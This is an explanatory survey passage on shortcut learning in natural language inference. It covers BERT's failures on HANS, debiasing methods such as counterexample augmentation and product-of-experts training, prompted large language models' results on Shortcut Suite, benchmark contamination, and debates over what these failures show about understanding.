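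Min and colleagues' most successful method takes a sentence from MNLI and swaps its subject and object. The original sentence, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", becomes the premise, and the swapped version, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", becomes the hypothesis. A program labels the pair non-entailment. Some of the labels are wrong. For example, "The seller met the buyer" does entail "The buyer met the seller". Min and colleagues added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each set. They compared these runs with the 100 runs on ordinary MNLI described earlier.

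Accuracy on subject-object swaps in HANS rose from 19% to 53% with 101 added pairs and to 100% with 405, about 0.1% of the size of MNLI. MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. The table shows how the largest set of added pairs affected accuracy on constructions it did not target.

| HANS pairs | Entailed: before → after | Non-entailed: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 100% → 86% | 41% → 89% |
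| Relative clauses | 99% → 89% | 33% → 83% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 83% → 66% | 45% → 81% |
| Passives | 100% → 67% | 1% → 13% |
| All subsequence pairs | 99% → 85% | 5% → 23% |
| All constituent pairs | 99% → 97% | 13% → 18% |

On prepositional phrases and relative clauses, the gains on non-entailed pairs are much larger than the losses on entailed ones. Training on swaps alone made BERT better at telling entailed from non-entailed pairs, as the missed-connection explanation predicts. On the subsequence pairs, an 18-point gain came with a 14-point loss, so most of the change there could come from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often in general.

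BERT did worse on passives overall after the extra training, accepting 67% of the entailed ones and 87% of the non-entailed ones. It may have learned to accept a hypothesis less often when it reverses the order of the premise's nouns, as every added pair did. Entailed passives also reverse the order, as in "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", while non-entailed passives keep it. The only other entailed overlap construction with reversed nouns, "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" with "The judges saw the athlete", had the second-largest drop, from 98% to 76%. But this rule can't explain all the gains, because non-entailed pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists" keep the nouns in order.

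Instead, adding 1,215 pairs with passive sentences left accuracy on the non-entailed passives at 1%. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT may not learn to represent passives well enough in pretraining for a small number of added examples to help. Consistent with this, BERT did learn them from McCoy and colleagues' much larger set when that set included both entailed and non-entailed passives.

### Easy features and rare counterexamples

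*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) treats grammatical information in BERT as a matter of degree rather than something the model either has or lacks. It proposes that whether a model uses a shortcut or the intended rule depends on how easily it can extract the feature for each from its pretrained vectors, and on how many training examples contradict the shortcut.

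They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL). Suppose two people have the same sentences, but only one has the labels saying whether each sentence contains some feature. MDL is the number of bits that person needs to send the labels to the other when both use a classifier trained on the labels already sent. A label to which the classifier gives a probability of *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.014 bits at 0.99. If the classifier learns the feature quickly, most labels take almost no bits and the MDL is low.

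For a shortcut feature *s* and an intended feature *t*, the relative extractability of the intended feature is

MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A ratio above 1 means that the intended feature is easier to extract.

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network, with no pretraining, on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was to check whether the sequence contained a 2. In one version the intended rule was to check for a 1, which is about equally easy, and the network learned the intended rule perfectly when only 0.1% of the training examples had a 2 without a 1. In another version the intended rule was to check whether the first and last numbers matched. The labels for this rule took about 398,000 bits to send, compared with 290 for the presence of a 1. The network kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

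Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In one of the 20 datasets, the intended rule was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" satisfies both. The ungrammatical version with "wounds" satisfies only the shortcut, so it is a counterexample. For each dataset, they found the lowest share of counterexamples at which a model's F1 score exceeded 0.99.

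The models needed fewer counterexamples when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models tended to learn the right rule even without counterexamples.

BERT's behavior on MNLI fits this account. Detecting that two sentences share all their words is probably much easier than comparing their subjects and objects, and very few MNLI pairs contradict the overlap heuristic. BERT can therefore represent subjects and objects and still not use them. The account may also explain why a few hundred swapped sentences helped so much, since adding 405 pairs more than doubles the 261 counterexamples in MNLI. But Lovering and colleagues used generated sentences, not MNLI, and they say their correlations do not establish cause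 and effect. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same preference for easily extracted features when a model learns from rewards.

Pretraining can change which rule a model tends to follow. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa models on data that fit a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well. Models can learn to favor the grammatical rule, but only after a great deal of pretraining. They learn to represent useful features much earlier than they start to favor them, which is another reason to distinguish representing a feature from using it.

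### Training alongside a biased model

Another approach changes how much a model learns from each existing example, so no one has to write counterexamples. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a small "biased" model that can use only the shortcut. For HANS, its inputs are measures such as the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. They then train BERT in combination with the biased model, keeping the biased model's weights fixed, and test BERT alone.

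The simplest combination is a product of experts. If the main model gives label *j* a probability of pⱼ and the biased model gives it bⱼ, the combined probability is

p̂ⱼ = pⱼbⱼ / Σₖ pₖbₖ

Training lowers the loss of the combination, −ln p̂ for the correct label, but changes only the main model.

Suppose the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and the biased model gives entailment 0.90, neutral 0.05 and contradiction 0.05. The main model gives each label 1/3. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 again, because the main model multiplies every label by the same number.

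If the correct label is entailment, the combination is already mostly right, so training pushes up the main model's score for that label with a strength of only 1 − p̂, or 0.10. If the correct label is neutral, the strength is 0.95. In ordinary training it would be 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 in both cases. The main model therefore learns much less from the easy pair and more from the counterexample.

The example also shows why copying the shortcut no longer helps the main model. Suppose nine in ten such pairs are entailments, close to the proportion in MNLI, and the rest are neutral or contradictions. The table compares a main model that gives each label equal probability with one that gives the same probabilities as the biased model.

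| Training | Main model | Loss on an entailed pair | Loss on another pair | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Undecided | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Ordinary | Copies the shortcut | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| Product of experts | Undecided | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| Product of experts | Copies the shortcut | 0.01 | 5.79 | 0.58 |

Copying the shortcut cuts the average loss by almost two thirds in ordinary training, but raises it in the product, because the product counts the same evidence twice and becomes overconfident. To lower the loss further, the main model has to find something that distinguishes the entailed pairs from the others.

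The mathematical justification assumes that, once the label is known, the shortcut feature carries no information about the rest of the example. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this is false. They added a token to MNLI hypotheses that usually indicated the label, and a second token that showed when the first was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the biased model's contribution whenever the first token was unreliable. When the biased model was removed, the main model assigned an average probability of only 22.5% to the label indicated by the first token, whereas an unbiased model would have assigned it 33%.

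On HANS, the product raised BERT's overall accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%, but it lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.2% to 83.0%. A simpler method did slightly better, with 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MNLI. It trains BERT alone but multiplies each example's weight by one minus the biased model's probability for the correct label, which would be 0.10 and 0.95 in the example above. Clark and colleagues found that results varied widely between runs, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain. They also point out that a model trained with the product learns little from easy examples, so it has, in effect, less training data.

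*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* proposed a similar product at about the same time. This method beat ordinary training on challenge sets, especially when the biased model captured the shortcut that the set tested. In Min and colleagues' comparison of published methods, one version averaged 58% on the non-entailed HANS pairs, compared with 15% for ordinary BERT, but only 75% on the entailed pairs, compared with 98%. Much of the gain came from BERT predicting "entailment" less often, including on many pairs where that answer was correct.

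### The shortcut can remain inside the model

Debiasing changes a model's answers, but the model's vectors may still encode the feature behind the shortcut. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used minimum description length to measure how easily a classifier could extract information about word overlap and negation from models' vectors. This information was easier to extract from debiased models.

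One possible explanation is that a model must detect overlap to correct for it, much as Clark and colleagues' model had to track the misleading token to cancel it. BERT also needs to track repeated words to reject subject-object swaps. So accessible information about overlap doesn't prove that a debiased model still relies on the shortcut. But if Lovering and colleagues are right about extractability, that information could help the model quickly relearn the shortcut when it is fine-tuned again on data with few counterexamples.

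### UNMASK: searching for shortcuts automatically

A product of experts needs a biased model, so someone has to suspect the shortcut first. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava presented in August 2026, automates this step. GPT-4o proposes surface patterns from unlabeled MNLI examples as short pieces of code, such as a test of whether the two sentences share more than two words. The program runs each pattern on 5,000 examples and keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Ten of the 625 proposals made the final list.

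Editing each of the ten patterns out of examples showed that BERT relied on nine of them. Removing the shared-word pattern lowered the probability BERT gave to entailment by 15 points on average. BERT did not measurably use the tenth, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it was the pattern most strongly associated with its label. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so learning it may have helped BERT little in training.

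Ravuru and Srivastava fed the patterns that BERT relied on into a biased model and trained BERT with a product of experts. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Test | Ordinary BERT | BERT with product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 84.6% | 83.7% |
| HANS, non-entailed overlap pairs | 9.5% | 54.3% |
| HANS, non-entailed subsequence pairs | 1.4% | 15.3% |
| HANS, non-entailed constituent pairs | 5.3% | 29.0% |
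| HANS, overall | 52.4% | 63.8% |

The 54.3% is the average of three runs, which scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%. Even the lowest score is well above ordinary BERT's average, but the scores vary so much that it is hard to tell how much the automatic search contributed. When Ravuru and Srivastava built the biased model from simple word statistics instead, BERT scored about 40% on the same pairs in a single run, which is within the range of the three UNMASK runs. They also state that accuracy on the entailed pairs stayed above 97% for all but one of the methods they tried. Their averages for BERT with the product imply an accuracy of about 95%, which is still a much smaller loss than in the earlier experiments.

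Two other methods in the same study show how deeply BERT relies on these patterns. Retraining only the final classifier on examples balanced for the patterns lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3.4 points without making it more robust. This is evidence against Delbari and Pilehvar's suggestion that BERT's main problem is a misplaced decision boundary, although MNLI may contain too few counterexamples to correct it. Erasing the patterns from BERT's vectors lowered the score by about 15 points, probably because it also removed information that BERT needs for valid inferences.

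A lack of counterexamples cannot fully explain BERT's failures. Ravuru and Srivastava also fine-tuned the smaller version of RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT, on MNLI in the ordinary way. It got 80.5% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, far more than BERT did even with the product of experts. The fine-tuning data was the same, so better pretraining apparently made word order easy enough to use that a few hundred counterexamples sufficed. RoBERTa still got only 30.2% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs and 40.7% of the constituent pairs right, and the product of experts raised these scores only to 36.4% and 52.0%.

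## The same tests on larger language models

RoBERTa scored better than BERT on HANS after more pretraining and the same fine-tuning data, so models with far more pretraining might avoid the shortcuts altogether. The result depends on whether researchers fine-tune the model on MNLI, as McCoy and colleagues did with BERT, or only describe the task in a prompt. Fine-tuning reinforces anything that predicts MNLI's labels, including word overlap. Prompting involves no further training, so any reliance on overlap must come from the model's earlier training or from examples in the prompt. The original HANS results concern only fine-tuned models, so a good score from a prompted model does not contradict them.

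### From RoBERTa to GPT-4o

Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned three models on MNLI, five times each: BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a lighter version of BERT.

| Model | MNLI, matched | HANS, non-entailed pairs | Stress test: "and false is not true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 82.1% | 9.6% | 54.6% |
| BERT | 84.3% | 32.4% | 56.0% |
| RoBERTa | 87.5% | 50.1% | 57.1% |

All three got over 97% of the entailed HANS pairs right. RoBERTa's 50.1% is probably an average of very different scores on the heuristics, since the RoBERTa scores that Ravuru and Srivastava report have almost the same average but are far higher on overlap pairs than on the rest. On the negation stress test, RoBERTa was only about one point better than BERT, so its extra pretraining, which helped with word order, hardly helped with an irrelevant "not".

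OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) made prompting popular. Its developers reported low scores on ANLI, an inference dataset whose annotators tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reports that no later paper announcing a large language model included an inference benchmark. The HANS scores for prompted models therefore come from other researchers, who used different prompts and samples.

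In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found that GPT-4o, prompted without examples, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. They cite an earlier HANS score of 75% for GPT-3.5. Their fine-tuned BERT models averaged 52% on HANS and labelled 94.7% of its pairs "entailment". When they added a graph of each sentence's meaning to GPT-4o's prompt, its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell to 75%. They found that the graphs exaggerated small differences in wording, so GPT-4o rejected more hypotheses of every kind. A model's overall HANS score can therefore rise even if the model gets no better at judging what follows from a sentence.

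### Shortcut Suite

The most detailed results for prompted models come from Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*. Their test suite, Shortcut Suite, has 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic and 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs. These are the scores with instructions but no examples:

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment: overlap / subsequence / constituent | HANS, non-entailment: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
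|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 69.5% / 58.6% / 67.5% | 83.8% / 58.3% / 40.2% |
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 96.7% / 95.8% / 96.7% | 100.0% / 73.5% / 80.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 76.2% | 81.3% / 88.6% / 77.9% | 97.7% / 48.6% / 47.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.1% | 76.9% / 72.8% / 60.6% | 40.0% / 46.4% / 25.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3% | 99.0% / 99.7% / 95.9% | 42.2% / 6.0% / 0.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7% | 66.9% / 61.6% / 77.8% | 40.7% / 53.8% / 34.9% |
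| Mistral 7B | 49.4% | 53.9% / 57.9% / 48.8% | 96.2% / 73.9% / 75.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.2% | 84.3% / 88.3% / 79.0% | 89.2% / 48.3% / 40.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.5% | 94.3% / 99.7% / 83.9% | 96.8% / 39.9% / 11.1% |

GPT-4 rejected every non-entailed overlap pair, including subject-object swaps, which McCoy and colleagues' first BERT model always got wrong. But it accepted more than a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence pairs and a fifth of the non-entailed constituent pairs. Llama 2 13B accepted almost every non-entailed pair in those two groups, as BERT had, even though the experimenters hadn't fine-tuned it on MNLI.

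Some of these scores reflect a preference for one label. Llama 2 13B leaned toward "entailment" on ordinary MNLI pairs as well. Mistral 7B leaned toward "neutral", which counts as non-entailment on HANS. Mistral matched GPT-4 on the non-entailed subsequence pairs but got only 57.9% of the entailed ones right, so it was much worse than GPT-4 at telling the two kinds of pairs apart.

The suite also includes a negation test, which adds phrases such as "and green is not red" to MNLI hypotheses. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, slightly below the larger BERT model's score on the similar stress test. BERT's mistakes had mostly been "neutral" answers, but GPT-4 gave more "contradiction" answers, which fits a cue-word shortcut better. However, the test is flawed because one of the added phrases is "and history never change", and a reader could reasonably doubt that a premise about something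 else entails it.

GPT-4 did worse on rewritten premises too. It scored 70.0% when a program put them into biblical English, as in "Thou and thy friends are not welcome here". On question pairs, it scored 73.7% on ordinary Quora data and 64.2% on PAWS, the dataset of scrambled sentences. Both drops are much smaller than BERT's on PAWS, though BERT had been fine-tuned on the Quora pairs.

### Reasoning step by step

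Yuan and colleagues also told the models to write out an analysis before answering, and they conclude that this notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. One of their examples is Llama 2 13B, whose accuracy on the non-entailed constituent pairs rose by 40.9 points. But its accuracy on the entailed constituent pairs fell by 42.0 points, so it had lost its preference for "entailment" without getting better at deciding which hypotheses follow.

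Averaging the scores over the six HANS groups separates these two effects:

| Model | Non-entailed pairs: direct answer → step by step | All pairs: direct answer → step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.8% → 57.3% | 63.0% → 65.2% |
| GPT-4 | 84.5% → 85.1% | 90.5% → 90.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 64.5% → 69.9% | 73.6% → 69.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.3% → 57.7% | 57.3% → 56.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.1% → 46.6% | 56.0% → 59.3% |
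| Mistral 7B | 82.0% → 72.2% | 67.8% → 74.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.2% → 80.1% | 71.5% → 69.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.3% → 76.3% | 71.0% → 75.1% |

Reasoning changed overall accuracy by at most seven points in either direction. For GPT-4, two larger changes cancelled out in the average. Its accuracy on the non-entailed constituent pairs rose from 80.0% to 94.0%, with almost no loss on the entailed ones, but its accuracy on the non-entailed subsequence pairs fell from 73.5% to 61.3%.

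A model's written analysis can repeat the shortcut. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini Pro wrote that the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers" restated the same idea, and answered "entailment".

Yuan and colleagues tried to measure the quality of such explanations by using another inference model to detect contradictions between the steps. By this measure, only 11.3% of GPT-4's explanations for the non-entailed overlap pairs were consistent, even though GPT-4 answered all of those pairs correctly. The checking model may have classified correct rejections of the hypothesis as contradictions in the reasoning.

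In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025), a prompt describing the steps of the task raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on inferences with metaphors from 61.0% to 81.5%. The experiment limited answers to five tokens, so the model could not write out its reasoning, and the gain must come from the more detailed instructions. Across the models tested, accuracy depended more on word overlap and sentence length than on whether a sentence contained a metaphor.

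### Do larger models rely on shortcuts more?

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when they answer directly, but their results only partly support this. The largest Llama 2 model did best without examples. Average accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs was 37.3% for the 7B model, 16.3% for the 13B model and 43.1% for the 70B model. Llama 3 fits the claim on subsequence and constituent pairs but not on overlap pairs, and its two sizes had almost the same accuracy over all pairs. GPT-4 is a clear counterexample if, as is widely assumed, it is larger than GPT-3.5.

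The claim holds best when the prompt includes three solved examples from MNLI. With those examples, the three Llama 2 models averaged 56.0%, 24.3% and 2.8%. The 70B model accepted nearly every HANS pair, although its score on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at 58%.

GPT-3.5 changed in the same direction. With three MNLI examples, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 23.8% on non-entailed pairs and rose from 65.2% to 93.8% on entailed pairs. Three random examples are too few to teach a model that overlap predicts entailment, so they more likely shifted its general preference among the labels. Yuan and colleagues then took the examples from HANS instead. Compared with using no examples, accuracy on non-entailed pairs was practically unchanged, at 60.5%, and accuracy over all pairs was nine points higher, at 72.0%. They nevertheless describe the result as still worse than using no examples.

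Madaan and colleagues found the opposite relation to size. They tested three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three models from Mistral on HANS, MNLI, SNLI, ANLI and a test of plausible explanations. Larger models did better within each family on every benchmark except the last, where scores levelled off at 70 billion parameters. These were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. They did poorly on most of the benchmarks when given no examples and much better when given one, but improved little after three or four.

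The two studies are compatible. A base model needs examples to learn the task's format. Madaan and colleagues appear to have taken these examples from the benchmark they were testing on, as Yuan and colleagues did in their more successful version. In fine-tuning experiments, Mosbach and colleagues also found that larger models generally did better on HANS.

Madaan and colleagues conclude that inference tests still separate good models from weaker ones, and even the best model stayed below 70% on ANLI. On MNLI, there may be little left to measure. The researchers read 40 of the 405B model's errors there and found some ambiguity in every one. In one example, the premise says that "they" wouldn't like it if you annexed Cuba, and the hypothesis calls annexing Cuba a great idea. MNLI's label is "contradiction", but the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of 100 people.

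### Fine-tuning Llama and Qwen on MNLI

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on a small part of MNLI. This tests whether MNLI still teaches the heuristics to a modern model, which results from prompting cannot show. The table shows their results beside Delbari and Pilehvar's.

| Fine-tuned model | MNLI, matched | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
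|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.3% | 97.7% | 32.4% |
| RoBERTa | 87.5% | 98.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |

Llama and Qwen have more than 50 times as many weights as this version of RoBERTa and did better on MNLI, yet they accepted more of the invalid HANS pairs. The small training set may be part of the reason. A random tenth of MNLI, for example, would contain only about 26 pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic.

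In Shortcut Suite, a prompted Llama 3 8B, which is a slightly different model from the fine-tuned one, averaged 83.9% on entailed HANS pairs and 59.2% on non-entailed ones. Fine-tuning on MNLI seems to have made Llama more likely to answer "entailment" on both kinds of pair. The fine-tuned model scored 30 points higher on MNLI than the prompted one, but its overall HANS accuracy was no better, at 69.6% against 71.5%.

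Gao and colleagues also tried describing the shortcut to the model in words. Their method makes two copies of each training example, one with a statement of the intended rule and one with a statement of the misleading rule. Training raises the probability of the correct answer in the first copy and lowers it in the second. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose to 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen, while accuracy on the entailed pairs fell by about one point or less. Simply adding the intended rule to the training prompts raised Llama's score by three points and lowered Qwen's by two.

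The old pattern is even clearer in smaller current models. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026) used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce a larger model's output probabilities. After standard distillation on MNLI data, students from the DeBERTa and Qwen 2.5 families scored about 82% on MNLI but only 52.3% and 51.7% on HANS.

Kannangara and Dutta's own method trains the student on paraphrases and gives more weight to examples where the larger model's prediction stays the same across the paraphrases. The DeBERTa student scored 61.5% on HANS with this method and 61.0% with paraphrases but no weighting. The Qwen student scored 55.0% with the weighting and 52.8% without it. With 50,000 original training examples, the full method brought DeBERTa to 68.2% and Qwen to 66.2%. More varied wording evidently helps, but both students remained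 far from reliable.

### Models of 2026

There appear to be no published HANS scores for the leading models of 2026. The nearest evidence is a November study of other inference tests, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. They prompted eight models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, and removed words that a person would need to judge the inference. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

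R = 100 × (altered score − chance) / (original score − chance)

OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 89.3% on MNLI, and its R was 70 with every noun removed. That is an accuracy of about 72.5%, far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. On ANLI its R was only 19. All seven models that answered directly kept much more of their performance on MNLI than on ANLI, so models can still solve much of MNLI using cues that remain without the nouns.

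To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions, and others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. With the sentences intact, the eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the pairs that avoided these cues, so they did not need the cues to draw these inferences. The pairs were easy, though, because the set includes only those where volunteers agreed with the intended label.

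When nouns were removed from the sentences, every model kept more of its performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words like "not", all seven models tested on this version kept less of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. The models can evidently rely on cue words when the sentence no longer contains enough information.

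Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the only model to keep about as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI. On the new pairs, however, it too did better without nouns when the hypotheses had MNLI's cues. It scored 77.9% on ANLI but only 71.8% on 400 ordinary MNLI pairs, well below fine-tuned BERT's 84%. Many of the 405B model's MNLI errors involved ambiguous pairs, so part of BERT's advantage may come from having learned the annotators' conventions.

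### What a high score means on a public test

McCoy and colleagues published HANS in 2019, so the pretraining data of later models may include it. Madaan and colleagues checked the pretraining data of two models they had trained, searching for eight-token sequences from each benchmark. They found little or no text from HANS, and no sign that contamination had raised scores on any benchmark.

This method can miss short sentences. "The doctors visited the lawyer" has only five words, so a run of eight tokens would have to continue into the hypothesis, and a match would depend on how the file separates the two sentences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched for runs of 13 words because short sentences turn up in any large collection of text, but most HANS sentences are shorter than 13 words.

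Another common check for memorization hides a word and asks the model to guess it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that Qwen3.8-27B recovered 43% to 70% of the hidden words in sentence-pair tasks, mostly by copying them from the other sentence. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the pair, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%. This check can't work for HANS hypotheses, because every word in them also appears in the premise.

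For MNLI and ANLI, they also compared pairs whose premises occurred in OLMo's pretraining data with pairs whose premises did not. The models were not more robust to missing words when the premise was in the pretraining data. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

BERT reached a perfect score on HANS after training on other sentences from the same templates, so a model can benefit from the dataset without seeing the test pairs. A large model could have learned the templates from copies of the code, papers that discuss them, or similar sentences in synthetic training data. A high HANS score is therefore weak evidence that a model with undisclosed training data would handle unfamiliar constructions.

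Low scores are easier to interpret, because exposure to the answers should only have raised them. GPT-4's 73.5% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs and Llama 3 70B's 11.1% on the constituent ones are real failures on those sentences, even if the models had seen them in training. Both models scored nearly perfectly on the overlap pairs, so the lower scores also make it unlikely that either had memorized the whole dataset. A fairer test of a current model would use new constructions as well as new words, with valid and invalid versions of each, so that a model couldn't score high through familiarity with the templates or a general preference for "non-entailment".

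## What the failures show about understanding

Researchers have drawn conclusions of very different strength from BERT's failures, and each needs different evidence. The weakest is that a high benchmark score does not show understanding. A stronger one is that a particular fine-tuned model did not understand its task, and the strongest is that models of this kind cannot understand language at all.

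| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A high score does not show understanding. | One model that scores well with a rule that requires no understanding |
| This fine-tuned model did not understand its task. | Errors by that model that the intended rule would not produce |
| Models of this kind cannot understand language. | A reason that applies to every such model, whatever its training data |

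The results on argument reasoning are enough to show that a high score doesn't prove understanding. BERT scored 75.0% in its best run without seeing the claims the arguments were meant to support, and the task can't be done as intended without those claims. High scores on challenge sets don't prove understanding either, since the BERT model that scored 100% on HANS may have just learned its templates.

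Few researchers dispute this claim, but it is hard to act on. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) propose that a benchmark should offer so few shortcuts that a system can get near-human scores only by using the required skills. They add that they know of no simple test for whether a benchmark measures what it should.

### Two verdicts on fine-tuned BERT

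Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". They also call BERT a very strong learner, because it picked up subtler cues than the simpler models did. These statements are compatible, since a strong learner trained on data full of cues will learn the cues.

The score of about 50% on the balanced test supports Niven and Kao's verdict on this model, since BERT's choice of warrant hardly depended on the claim. But the word "nothing" in their verdict goes further than the evidence, because a model with accurate information about search engines and monopolies would get the same score if it ignored the claim. In an updated version of the paper, they also confirm that training on negated claims raises accuracy above chance, though they attribute the gain to cues.

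McCoy and colleagues are more cautious. They write that high scores on inference tests "may be due to" invalid heuristics, and that the fault could lie in the models' inductive biases, the training data, or both. Their caution is justified because low HANS scores do not show which rule BERT applied.

Some later summaries dropped this caution. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes BERT's performance on MNLI as "predicated on" its use of overlap heuristics. HANS does not show this. The heuristics apply only when the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, which is true of only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs (0.6%). BERT's results on SNLI suggest that it may use a looser preference for shared words much more widely, but that is a separate finding.

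### Competence and performance

A person or an animal can fail a test and still have the ability it measures. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to machines Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is how it behaves when it has to use that knowledge. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an unsupported object that floats than at one resting on a surface. They probably drop things because they have poor control of their hands.

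A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees might be unable to speak only because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people who used sign language. Nim learned some signs but not the syntax.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer: give machines human limitations, give people the machines' limitations, or adapt the task to each. In one example, most image classifiers label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". When researchers trained such networks on pictures in which texture no longer predicted the label, they classified by shape. Firestone concludes that the networks had been able to use shape all along, but nothing in their training had required it.

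BERT seems to respond to new training data in much the same way as the image classifiers. Adding a few hundred swapped sentences to MNLI was enough to teach it to reject subject-object swaps. The babies already expected objects to fall before anyone changed the test, but the image classifiers and BERT needed new training, which produced different models. The added sentences therefore show what BERT can learn from its pretrained weights, not that the model fine-tuned on ordinary MNLI had understood swaps and failed to express it.

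One could excuse the original model's failures only by finding something that kept it from using an ability it already had. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes three such obstacles: irrelevant test demands, too little computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the network.

One study that has been called unfair compared people and language models on verb agreement in deeply nested sentences. People did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Lack of practice cannot explain the failures of fine-tuned BERT, because it had trained on all of MNLI.

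A lack of time doesn't explain BERT's errors either. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reports Katzir's objection to applying the distinction between competence and performance to language models. Katzir argues that people can recover from a misreading if they have more time, whereas "further time and resources are of no use" to a language model. This isn't true of newer reasoning models, which often do better when they generate more text before answering. But the objection applies to BERT, which passes each pair of sentences through its layers once and then gives a label.

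Interference is more plausible. Millière and Rathkopf mention a small network that had learned a general method for modular addition, but memorized examples still caused it to make mistakes. BERT might similarly represent who did what to whom, as its success on verb agreement suggests, but still base its answer on repeated words. That would be a reason to credit it with some knowledge of syntax, but it would not change the assessment of the fine-tuned model, which still accepted every swap in the original experiment.

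### People misread some of these sentences too

Several HANS templates come from research on how people misread sentences. In one experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some answered "yes" when asked whether Jerry had played the violin. We would not normally conclude from this mistake that they did not understand English.

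*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Saying that BERT lacks understanding because it fails on sentences like the one about Jerry would be anthropofabulation. This objection does not excuse BERT's performance on HANS as a whole, because people's errors, unlike BERT's, were spread evenly over the two labels.

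Comparisons with people can also unfairly favor the model, because models train on far more of a dataset than human annotators see. Linzen suggests, not very seriously, giving people the same exposure to the dataset's quirks.

### Test sets made of a model's mistakes

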